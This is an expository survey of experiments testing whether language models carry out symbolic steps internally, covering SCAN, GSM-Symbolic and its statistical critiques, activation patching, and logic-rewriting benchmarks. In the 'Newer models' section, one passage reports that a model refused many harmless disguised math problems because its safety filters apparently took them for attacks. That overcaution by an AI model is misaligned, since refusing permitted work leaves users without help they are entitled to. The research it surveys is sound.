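# Testing whether language models carry out symbolic operations internally: tasks that mix language with symbols

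## What a symbolic step inside a language model would be

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. A hybrid task is a question, stated at least partly in ordinary language, whose answer follows from a formal operation, such as adding two numbers, substituting a value for a name or drawing a conclusion from premises. Researchers use hybrid tasks to test whether a model carries out the operation as a distinct step in its internal computation or reaches the answer by pattern matching, using associations with particular words, numbers and formats in its training text.

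Here is a small one. Let the glorp of a number be the number after it. What is the glorp of seven?

Two very different systems can answer that the glorp of seven is eight. One looks up seven in a memorised table that covers the numbers from one to a hundred. The other applies a rule that adds one to any number. They agree on every number up to a hundred, but for 4,318 the rule gives 4,319 and the table has no entry. The psychologist Gary Marcus made the same distinction in *Relations between Variables* (2003). He argued that a table pairing 1 with Adam, 2 with Eve, 3 with Cain and 4 with Abel does not apply an abstract relationship between variables, because it stops at its last entry.

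Real systems are rarely that clear-cut. Marcus also gives four training pairs in which the output copies the input (1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000) and asks what 1111 should give. People answer 1111. But the rightmost digit was 0 in every training pair, so 1110 fits the evidence equally well, and some networks produce it. Such a network is not a lookup table, because it gives an output for an input that was not in its training data, but it has learned something other than "copy the input".

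Another problem with language models is that nobody can be sure which items are new to them. Developers routinely train them on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, and that much text contains a great deal of counting, including many instances of "seven, eight". A right answer about the glorp of seven is therefore almost no evidence, and a right answer about the glorp of 4,318 is only somewhat better evidence.

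### A working definition

The field has no agreed definition of a typed symbolic step. Griffiths and colleagues consider this an open problem and call for both better tools for looking into networks and a theoretical and philosophical account of when one type of system implements another. As a working definition, a typed symbolic step is an operation that takes inputs of a stated kind (a number, a name, a role, a proposition), returns an output of a stated kind, and works the same way for every input of the stated kind.

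Adding a step to the question shows what that would require of a model. Suppose the question is "What is twice the glorp of seven?" The glorp of seven is eight, and twice eight is sixteen. If the model reaches sixteen by symbolic steps, five things should hold.

1. A variable is distinct from its value. Something in the model's state stands for "the number asked about", and it can hold seven or 4,318.
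2. The operation applies uniformly. It treats unfamiliar numbers as it treats familiar ones.
3. The intermediate value is separable. Eight exists inside the model apart from the seven that went in and the sixteen that comes out.
4. The answer depends causally on that value. Change the eight to a five inside the model, and it answers ten.
5. Inputs and outputs have fixed kinds. Adding one takes a number and returns a number, which doubling can then take. A month or a person's name in that place is an error, or calls for a different operation.

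A pocket calculator has all five marks, but a system can have some without the others. Suppose a system used two memorised tables in series, one for glorps and one for doubling. It would have a separable intermediate value, and its answer would causally depend on that value, but neither table could handle a new number. So finding and editing the eight doesn't show that a system uses a rule. Experimenters also have to test it on numbers that no table would contain.

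### Where the marks come from

In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon (1975) gave the standard statement of the symbolic view of thinking. They described a physical symbol system, which consists of physical patterns called symbols, expressions built from them, and processes that create, modify, reproduce and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process the system can carry out. A symbol may designate any expression, an early form of the distinction between a variable and its value. Expressions persist until something changes them, so a later step can use an earlier result. Newell and Simon hypothesised that such a system has the necessary and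 sufficient means for general intelligent action, an empirical claim that they allowed could be false.

The rival tradition started from networks of neuron-like units, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed in 1943 can in principle compute any logical function. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned to classify patterns by adjusting the weights of its connections. Multilayer networks and backpropagation, which trains the weights across several layers, revived this approach in the 1980s under the name connectionism, according to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024).

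*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) argues against this revival. It compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". In the connectionist machine, a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. The classical operation responds to form, so it applies uniformly to any conjunction, including one whose halves are long formulas. The required form (here, a conjunction) partly serves as a kind.

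Relabeling the nodes of the connectionist machine leaves its transitions unchanged, whereas changing the symbols on the classical machine's tape changes what the machine does. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore don't count a system as classical if it contains symbolic expressions but its operation doesn't depend on their structure. The causal mark is taken almost unchanged from this requirement. Similarly, a researcher who finds a vector in a language model and labels it "eight" may have added only a label that plays no part in the model's computation.

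Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network can implement a classical architecture, but wrote that it would then describe only the machinery underneath the symbols. The main connectionist reply, Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), rejects this role for networks. It holds that the activities of a network's units correspond to features finer than the concepts people name, and that a symbolic description of the network is an approximation, related to the real account roughly as classical mechanics is to quantum mechanics. The approximation is good for a person consciously following a rule but rough for intuition. The network satisfies many soft numerical constraints at once, and the outcome can look like a hard rule even when the network applied none.

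Smolensky also described how a system might move from one condition to the other. At first, it could solve a problem by retrieving rules stored in words and following them step by step. With practice, its connections would adjust until they produced the answer to the same problem before it had retrieved the first rule.

Other replies disputed the premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn take connectionism to do without structured representations, when connectionists had made numerous attempts to build them. (Smolensky's tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for a role by a vector for whatever fills it, became one of the best known.)

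Marcus gave the most precise version of uniform application. People who are told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", infer "frum", though they have never met either word. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) opens with this example. The later chapter focuses on functions that are universally quantified, meaning they apply to everything in their domain ("for all x such that x is an integer"), and one-to-one, meaning each output belongs to a single input. Every new input to such a function has a new output, so the answer can't come from memory. Glorp, which is f(x) = x + 1, is one of these functions. "Is x odd?" is not one-to-one because it has only two outputs, and Marcus leaves such cases open because it is harder to be sure of the mechanism. Of the earlier ideas, Marcus's stated domain is the closest to the fixed kinds in the working definition.

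Marcus accepts that networks can have such functions. A simple linear network with one node for each variable almost inevitably computes one. With a connection weight of 1.0 it computes f(x) = x for any number x, and with a weight of 2.0 it computes f(x) = 2x. A network that spreads a variable over many nodes may or may not compute a universal function. Language models are of this second kind, because they represent each token as a long list of numbers, so on this analysis the question has to be settled by experiment rather than from their architecture. People do not always generalise freely either. In one study that Marcus cites, volunteers pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the experimenters secretly distorted the feedback at one or two locations. The volunteers corrected their aim near those locations and made smaller corrections farther away.

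Griffiths and colleagues think the behavioural evidence once cited for symbols in the human mind has lost most of its force, because neural networks can now combine familiar parts in new ways, produce novel sentences and learn from few examples. They argue that a symbolic system may still describe the problem correctly, while the mechanism that solves it only approximates that system. They expect networks to fall somewhere between implementing symbols and doing without them. Their subject is the mind, but the argument also applies to a model that answers glorp questions. Answers that agree with the rule show which problem the model solves, but not how it solves it.

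### The tasks

Most of the experiments draw on six families of hybrid task.

- Commands turned into actions: "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced the best-known set, SCAN.
- Last letters and coin flips: join the last letters of "Ada Lovelace", or say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google used both in 2022 to test chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out reasoning before its answer.
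- Word problems: school arithmetic inside a story. Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved algebra problems of this kind in 1964, and OpenAI's GSM8K collection of 2021 is the usual modern starting point.
- Deduction from stated rules: cold things are blue, the stone is cold, is the stone blue? The bAbI tasks, which Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published in 2015, include early examples for neural networks.
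- Tracking objects: a story moves things between people or places and then asks where one of them is. This too goes back to bAbI.
- Code-like programs: set a to 3, set b to a, print b. Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever trained networks to predict the output of short programs in 2014.

Results on SCAN depend almost entirely on which commands the experimenters held back from training. The set has 20,910 commands, built from 13 words. When Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks (an older design that reads a text word by word) on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. They then trained networks on "jump" only by itself, along with every kind of composed command for the other verbs, and tested them on commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left". The best score was 1.2 per cent. A learner with the rule that "x twice" means doing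 x and then x again would have needed only the meaning of "jump" to carry out "jump twice".

The same test with "turn left" gave 90.3 per cent accuracy. Lake and Baroni attribute the higher score to the training data, where the action for turning left also appears in the outputs of other commands, such as "walk left", while the jumping action appears only with the bare word "jump". The "turn left" test still produced odd errors, such as one network decoding "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failing on "jump right and turn left". Adding composed "jump" commands to the training set gradually raised accuracy on the "jump" test, to 38.3 per cent with eight of them and 88.4 per cent with thirty-two, whereas learning a rule should have raised it all at once.

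Lake and Baroni themselves raise a charitable reading, that the training data gave the network no evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The network's internal vectors fit this reading. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Under the working definition, the network may have failed to put "jump" in the right kind, and the test cannot distinguish that from lacking an operation that covers the kind. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) showed in *Jump to better conclusions* that SCAN does not always measure the generalisation its designers intended. They reversed the task, so that a network had to recover the command from the actions, and found that networks that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversal.

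These were small networks, and later ones do much better, but the design problem remains. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 53 simple tasks and chained them into 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. Across nine models, a composite task usually reached a given accuracy after its parts had. This would happen if the model reused the parts, but also if the longer task were simply harder. Liu and colleagues say that the division into parts is a feature of their task design, and they do not claim that it reflects the model's internal units.

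### Looking inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens; a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", to take an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Liu and colleagues write what layer ℓ does to it in two lines:

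$$h_\ell^{\text{attn}} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}(h_{\ell-1}))$$

$$h_\ell = h_\ell^{\text{attn}} + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(h_\ell^{\text{attn}}))$$

LN rescales the vector, Attn is the attention step, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to what is already there, so a later layer can still read a value that an earlier one wrote.

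The attention step moves information between positions through several components called heads. In "What is twice the glorp of seven?", the model has to produce its answer at the last position, where the vector contains nothing about seven until a head copies that information there. Some heads are quite general. Griffiths and colleagues report that induction heads copy earlier material largely regardless of its content. Heads also work together in circuits, which can be fragile. For example, one circuit completes a sentence about John and Mary by picking Mary as the person to whom John gives a drink, but it stops working after small changes of syntax.

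A transformer can implement a rule. In *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed a transformer's weights instead of training them. Their network computes parity, which is whether a string holds an odd or even number of ones. Every position attends to every other, and the network adds up the ones and converts an odd total to 1 and an even total to 0. Training does not necessarily produce such a rule. When Weng and colleagues trained a small language model, T5, on symbolic operations such as addition with problems of ten to twenty digits, it did best within that range and worse on both longer and shorter problems, which would be unexpected if it were applying a general rule for addition.

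Researchers mainly use two methods to find out what a trained model has learned. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a value from the model's vectors. For the question about twice the glorp of seven, one would run the model on many questions of that form, record the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, and train the classifier to predict the glorp. If the classifier then reads "eight" correctly on questions it wasn't trained on, the vector contains that information, though the model may not use it.

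Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests for use. The experimenter runs the model on a second question, copies part of its internal state into the run on the original one, and watches the answer. Take as the second question "What is three times the number before six?", which has five as its intermediate value and fifteen as its answer. Copy the vector at the place where the probe found the glorp. If the answer stays at sixteen, that vector did not matter. Fifteen would mean that the copy carried the finished answer across. Fourteen would suggest that it carried the six, since the glorp of six is seven and twice seven is fourteen. Only ten is what one expects if the vector held the intermediate value and the model went on to double it. The choice of second question does a lot here. Had it been "What is twice the glorp of four?", the result would have been ten whether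 the vector carried the four, the five or the final answer. (The formal theory of when such swaps show that a network implements an algorithm is called causal abstraction.)

For any hybrid task, we can ask whether the answer is right, whether the intermediate value is present inside the model, and whether the model uses that value. Each question needs different evidence, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next. A model can answer sixteen from memory without representing the eight, or it can contain a detectable eight that has no effect on the answer. It can also compute the eight and pass it on but then double it incorrectly, in which case a test that checks only answers would count the glorp step as missing.

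## Word problems with the names and numbers changed

If a model solves a school word problem by applying a rule, it should still solve it when the child in the story has a different name and number of toys. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this. It took 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection so popular that its test questions may have been in models' training data, turned each into a template, and generated 50 variants from each template.

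In one of the original problems, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. How many balls came in the tube? The solution adds the known counts, 31 + 8 + 9 = 48, and subtracts them from the total, 62 − 48 = 14. The template replaces the counts with x, y and z, so the answer is always total − (x + y + z). A program then fills in new names and numbers, with x, y and z between 5 and 100, the total between 100 and 500 and the answer between 85 and 200. One possible variant has 40 blocks, 25 animals, 60 rings and a total of 245 toys, which leaves 120 balls. Other templates have extra conditions, such as that a division must give a whole number.

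This gave 5,000 questions, arranged as 50 test sets of 100. Each model received eight worked examples and wrote out its reasoning before answering.

Of the 25 models, 22 did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the median fall was 5.9 percentage points. Microsoft's small Phi-2 went from 53.0 to 41.4 per cent. The strongest models fell less. OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95.0 to 94.9 and its o1-preview from 96.0 to 92.7. The largest fall, from 50.0 to 25.6 for Google's Gemma-7b, is probably a clerical error. The results list exactly the same score and spread for the instruction-tuned version of that model, and Gemma-7b scored 47.7 in a later rerun.

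Scores also varied between test sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores were around 15 points apart. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing only the numbers, but Mirzadeh and colleagues found it both striking and concerning that names had any effect.

### Extra clauses

They also made the problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, dropping to $0.50 after ten minutes, so an hour costs $31. An added clause cuts the price again after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24, and another takes a quarter off bills above $10, which brings it to $18. Gemma2-9b-it scored 79.1 per cent on the ordinary variants, 68.1 with one added clause and 41.8 with two. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9 to 88.0 with two, and o1-preview's did not fall. Longer problems give any solver more chances to make a mistake, so these results are weak evidence about how the models solve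 them.

The more famous result comes from adding clauses that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On GSM-NoOp, a set of such problems, Phi-3-mini scored 18.0 per cent, compared with 80.7 without the extra clauses. GPT-4o fell from 94.9 to 63.1, and o1-preview from 92.7 to 77.4. Some models still did poorly when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question, though others that were weaker on plain problems improved a good deal.

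Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that current models probably cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data".

### The argument over statistics

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that a hundred original questions is a small sample. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of them, and a 95 per cent confidence interval around that score runs from about 80 to 93, which includes its average of 82.1 on the variants. The paper adds that the variation between test sets is no larger than expected from a model that gets each question right with some fixed probability.

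They also noticed that the toy template cannot generate the question it came from, because the original total of 62 and answer of 14 are both below the ranges it allows. The larger numbers alone could lower accuracy. Using error rates they had measured on plain addition, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the arithmetic in the toy problem right 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers near the original ones, and 82.1 per cent with the template's numbers. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was less than one percentage point.

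Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem solves it every time, whoever the story is about, rather than with probability 0.88. The relevant figure is then how often a model that solved the original question also solves versions with only the names changed, and for Gemma2-9b it is below 100 per cent. This is a good argument for comparing individual questions, and because the numbers stay the same, harder arithmetic can't explain the failures. But a system that applies a rule and occasionally makes mistakes would also fail this standard, as people sometimes do.

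Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main experiment on 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download), with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. For each model they fitted a mixed model, a regression that allows for groups of related questions:

$$\text{Correct} \sim \text{Variant} + (1 \mid \text{Id})$$

Here Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a changed one, and Id is the template. The last term is a random intercept, which gives every template its own baseline difficulty. Written out, the probability p of a right answer to version i of template j follows

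$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \, \text{Variant}_{ij} + u_j$$

where u_j is the intercept for template j and β₁ is the effect of changing the names and numbers.

The intercept matters because 50 variants of the toy problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. A model that cannot handle the story will tend to miss all of them. Templates also differ in difficulty. For Gemma-2-9b, a template one standard deviation harder than average cuts the odds of a right answer by a factor of about 24. Treating 5,000 answers as independent therefore makes the result look far more precise than it is. Psycholinguists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, in which a researcher generalises from a particular set of sentences without allowing for the chance features of that set. For the same reason, Długosz and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling whole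 templates rather than single answers, repeating this 2,000 times.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change at the 5 per cent level. Twenty such tests would produce about one false positive even if the changes to the problems had no effect. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction, only Phi-2's change, a fall from 60.0 to 39.7 per cent, remained significant.

The other models may still have been affected. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, close to the original finding. A hundred templates are too few to reliably establish an effect of that size in a single model. But the 20 results are not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be easier than their variants, every model would tend to score lower on the variants.

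### Larger numbers and different prompts

The originals were easier in at least one respect, because their numbers were smaller. Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in the two sets and found a clear shift towards larger values in the variants (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12, which means that the cumulative distributions differ by up to 12 percentage points). Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in range. To measure how much this matters, Długosz and colleagues gave each question a digit load:

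$$\gamma = \sum_{n \in N} \log_{10} n$$

N contains every integer written as a numeral in the question. The load is about 5.1 for the original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, and about 7.2 for the variant with 40, 25, 60 and 245. The measure ignores fractions, number words and the difficulty of carrying.

They then added the load to the regression, as Correct ~ Variant + γ_c + (1 | Id), where γ_c is the load minus its average. The effect of changing the question was no longer significant in four of the eight affected models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the odds ratio rose a good deal, from 0.33 to 0.59, where 1 would mean no effect. For Gemma-2b, it rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, so the loss of significance there is weak evidence that load explains the effect.

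However, Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found 98.9 per cent correct on GSM8K and 98.3 per cent on the variants. On a problem with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about two points. The model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points in their results, but by only 3.4 in the rerun. Larger numbers probably explain part of the fall, and how much depends on the model.

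Długosz and colleagues also gave the eight affected models four other prompt formats, to separate the possible difficulties. One rewords the worked examples. Another lists the known quantities under the heading "Given" and the goal under "To find", so that the model has less to keep track of. The other two ask for a Python function, with or without the same headings, which a computer runs so that the model does no arithmetic. The table gives the percentage correct on the original problems and then on the variants for four of the models.

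| Prompt format | Phi-2 | Gemma-2b | Gemma-2-9b | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60.0 → 39.7 | 19.0 → 12.0 | 69.0 → 61.1 | 55.0 → 47.4 |
| Reworded | 45.0 → 37.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 21.0 → 16.6 |
| With headings | 63.0 → 46.0 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 16.0 → 13.2 |
| Python | 63.0 → 66.6 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 68.0 → 65.8 | 48.0 → 55.1 |
| Python with headings | 66.0 → 63.8 | 16.0 → 13.4 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 49.0 → 49.9 |

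The cause is clearest for Phi-2, whose gap disappears when Python does the calculations, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it. Gemma-2-9b showed a significant gap only with the original prompt and was little affected by large numbers, so Długosz and colleagues suspect that it had learned patterns tied to that prompt's wording. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer under the two new prose formats, perhaps because it struggled to follow an unfamiliar layout and solve a problem at the same time.

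Długosz and colleagues read Gemma-2b's results as a sign of fragile variable binding, meaning trouble linking each quantity to its value, because the gap between its scores on the originals and the variants vanished when the prompt listed the quantities. The scores don't support this very well. Compared with the reworded prompt, the prompt with headings raised the model's score by less than four points on the variants and lowered it by nine on the originals, which better tracking of quantities should not do. Długosz and colleagues call all these diagnoses hypotheses, which would need tests inside the models.

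### Smaller changes, and a look inside

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) changed either the names or the number format in 677 GSM8K problems. Changing the number format, such as writing "5 dollars" for "$5", keeps the arithmetic the same. They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but missed the rewritten version. Mistral-7B flipped on 45.1 per cent of the problems, Llama-3-8B on 33.5 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B on 28.8 per cent. New names caused flips in 18 to 27 per cent of the original and rewritten pairs that used them, and new number formats in 40 to 63 per cent.

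The higher rates are a little hard to believe. To flip on 63 per cent of the number-format pairs, Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63 per cent of those originals and at most 37 per cent of the rewritten versions. When Długosz and colleagues changed the numbers themselves, two other instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B lost only seven and nine points. Faulty rewriting, or trouble extracting the final answer, might account for some of the difference. The count also includes only pairs where the model solved the original and missed the variant. An inconsistent model will sometimes do the reverse, and without counting those cases it is impossible to tell whether the change made the problems harder for the model or its answers simply vary.

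Han and colleagues then looked for the layer where the two runs diverged. They used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at any layer into the token the model would predict if it stopped there. In Mistral-7B, the predictions diverged at layer 9.1 on average for flipped pairs and at layer 11.6 for the other pairs. The other two models showed a similar gap of about two layers.

Han and colleagues also used activation patching on 60 flipped problems per model. They copied vectors, one layer at a time, from the run on the original problem into the run on the rewritten problem, at the token positions where the runs diverged. This restored the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, 3 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. They infer that Llama's failures pass through a narrow part of the network, while those of the other models spread across many layers. If so, Llama's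 failures should be easier to repair, and they were slightly easier. Adding a correction vector to the model's state fixed 12.2 per cent of Llama's failures, 7.2 per cent of Qwen's and 5.2 per cent of Mistral's.

None of this shows which operation failed, because the copied vectors come from a run that reached the right answer and may carry that answer. The experimenter would need to copy vectors from a problem with a different intermediate value and a different answer, as in the glorp example, to find out whether the patch repaired a misread number, a lost variable or only the final output.

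### Newer models

Building templates by hand is slow, so Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) automated it in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A language model extracts the formula a + a/d, and a program checks that it gives 72. The model then proposes new values, such as 30 friends and "a fifth as many", and the program computes the new answer, 36. After strict filtering, 732 changed GSM8K problems remained.

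Barker and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 25.8 points for Gemma4, 19.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 12.2 for GPT-OSS. They measure every fall from 100 per cent because GPT-OSS had solved the source problems, but the other two models may not have. On 2,000 unchanged GSM8K problems, the three models scored 81.4, 83.0 and 94.3 per cent. Measured from those scores, the falls are about 7, 2 and 6 points, though this comparison is rough because the questions differ. On two collections of simpler problems, MAWPS and MultiArith, all three models did better on the changed problems than on the full set of originals, presumably because keeping only problems GPT-OSS had solved removed the hard ones.

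*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a rerun of the irrelevant-clause experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Because Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, the rerun used 945 new ones, with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. But when GPT-5.5 audited the clauses, it judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models' accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

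Some of the rejected clauses plainly matter. In one, officials review three of a player's baskets and confirm them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, so a model that adjusts the total has read the problem properly. But a language model decided which clauses were fair, and its filter may have removed the questions that language models get wrong. Claude Opus, as a second auditor, kept three times as many clauses, though the falls in accuracy were still indistinguishable from zero. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* also defends models that leave unusually small apricots out of a count, on the grounds that the questioner must have mentioned them for a reason. That defence is generous, since the size of an apricot doesn't affect whether it should be counted. Human judges would be a better check on which clauses are fair.

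Frontier models also cope with much stranger changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for school students, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or weaving two problems together. They told the models how to undo all but the simplest disguise. Accuracy fell by 3 per cent on average for GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about half for some smaller open-weight models. It fell by 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, but mainly because the model refused to process many of the disguised prompts. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook them for attacks.

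Frontier models are still not fully consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) introduces a benchmark of elementary tasks, some in text and some with images, that tests whether a model can solve a task on repeated runs and also solve close variants of it. Models from several providers fail some tasks that people find straightforward. However, one group of variants is about identifying colours, so a failure on this benchmark may not involve arithmetic.

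### What a change in accuracy can show

Suppose a model solves the toy problem but fails when only the child's name is changed. If the model always picks its most probable next token, as most of these experiments required, the failure is not due to chance. So the name affected some part of the process that leads from the text to the answer, even though the formula for the answer doesn't include the name.

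A model that fails when the names are changed may still carry out some steps symbolically. It has to read the story, link each number to its object, choose the operations, carry them out and write the result where the marking program will find it. A failure at any of these steps can get the answer marked wrong, just as a pocket calculator would fail the test if its user mistyped the problems. Changing the numbers too makes failure even weaker evidence against symbolic steps, because the new sums may be harder, and both people and models make more errors on harder sums.

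Steady accuracy also leaves the question open. All 50 variants of the toy problem can be solved with the same steps: add three numbers and subtract the sum from a fourth. A system that had memorised these steps for stories about toys, and others for stories about phone calls, could pass every variant without any general way of turning a story into an equation. The GSM-Symbolic templates and variants have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

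Nearly all these experiments also let the model write out its reasoning. Once it has written "31 + 8 + 9 = 48", it can read the 48 from the text before subtracting. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that the network ever held 48 as a separate internal value, or that changing that value would change the answer.

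## Logic problems rewritten without changing the answer

A deduction task states facts and rules in ordinary language and asks what follows from them. Rewriting one doesn't risk making the arithmetic harder, as changing the numbers in a word problem does. But experimenters have to stop a model from using general knowledge instead of the premises. For example, a model could answer "All cats are mammals, and no mammals are minerals. Are any cats minerals?" without the premises.

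One remedy is to use invented words. In PrOntoQA, which Abulhair Saparov and He He published in 2022, a program generates rules about a small world of wumpuses and jompuses, and the model must decide whether a claim is true. The GPT-3 models that Saparov and He tested usually took valid single steps, but when several steps were possible, they often took one that led away from the answer.

Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, use invented words in syllogisms, which are arguments built from statements such as "all a are b" and "no a are b". Two of their rules are:

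$$\text{All } a \text{ are } b,\ \ \text{All } b \text{ are } c \ \vdash\ \text{All } a \text{ are } c$$

$$\text{All } a \text{ are } b,\ \ \text{No } b \text{ are } c \ \vdash\ \text{No } a \text{ are } c$$

The sign ⊢ means that the statements on the left prove the one on the right. Suppose that all preac are verde, all verde are usni, and no usni are ramer. The first rule combines the first two premises into "all preac are usni". This proposition is the intermediate value, and it appears nowhere in the problem. The second rule combines it with the last premise to give "no preac are ramer". Each rule applies only to statements of certain forms, with any words in place of a, b and c.

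Invented words don't remove every shortcut. A model could learn to answer "no" whenever one of the premises starts with "no", for example.

A model that has learned the first rule should be able to apply it to a chain of any length. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues fine-tuned FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini to pick out the premises needed for a proof from a list of about forty. When they left the shortest chains out of the training data, accuracy on those chains fell from 98 to 76 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 99 to 84 per cent for FLAN-T5. Leaving out the longest chains made almost no difference to accuracy on long chains. The drop on short chains is evidence against the models having learned the rule, but some of it comes from strict marking. At the shortest length, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rises by 26 points if answers with unnecessary premises count as correct. The model may include these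 premises because it was trained only on long answers.

### Editing the formula

Rewriting logic problems by hand is slow, and it is easy to change the answer by accident. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) automates the rewriting by storing each problem as both text and a formula. A program changes one operator in the formula, then a solver recomputes the answer and accepts the edit only if the answer stays the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrites the affected sentence to match the new formula. Human judges accepted 89 of the 90 rewritten sentences they checked.

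Suppose figs cost less than plums, figs cost less than limes, and limes cost less than plums, and we want to know which fruit is cheapest. In symbols, the premises are figs < plums, figs < limes, limes < plums. Changing the last "<" to ">" swaps limes and plums in the ranking, but figs are still the cheapest. The new premise contradicts the old one, so the rewritten problem is not a paraphrase.

In ordering puzzles like this, the program swaps "less than" with "greater than" and "equal" with "not equal". In problems written in first-order logic, it can change "or" to "and", swap "or" with "one or the other but not both", or delete a "not". The problems came from three existing collections: FOLIO, Logical Deduction (the ordering puzzles) and AR-LSAT, which uses questions from the American law school admission test.

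Thatikonda and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Editing the puzzles hardly changed overall accuracy. Gemma3-27B solved 84.3 per cent of the ordering puzzles before any edits and 84.7 per cent after four. However, only 50 of the 300 puzzles allowed a fourth edit, and the other 250 kept their original scores.

The flip rate is more informative. It is the share of edited problems on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The table shows this percentage after one edit for six of the models, all of which wrote out their reasoning.

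| Model | FOLIO | Ordering puzzles | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 41.2 | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| Gemma3-27B | 16.2 | 9.7 | 21.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 23.5 | 23.4 | 29.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4 | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.3 | 4.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 | 0.8 | 11.2 |

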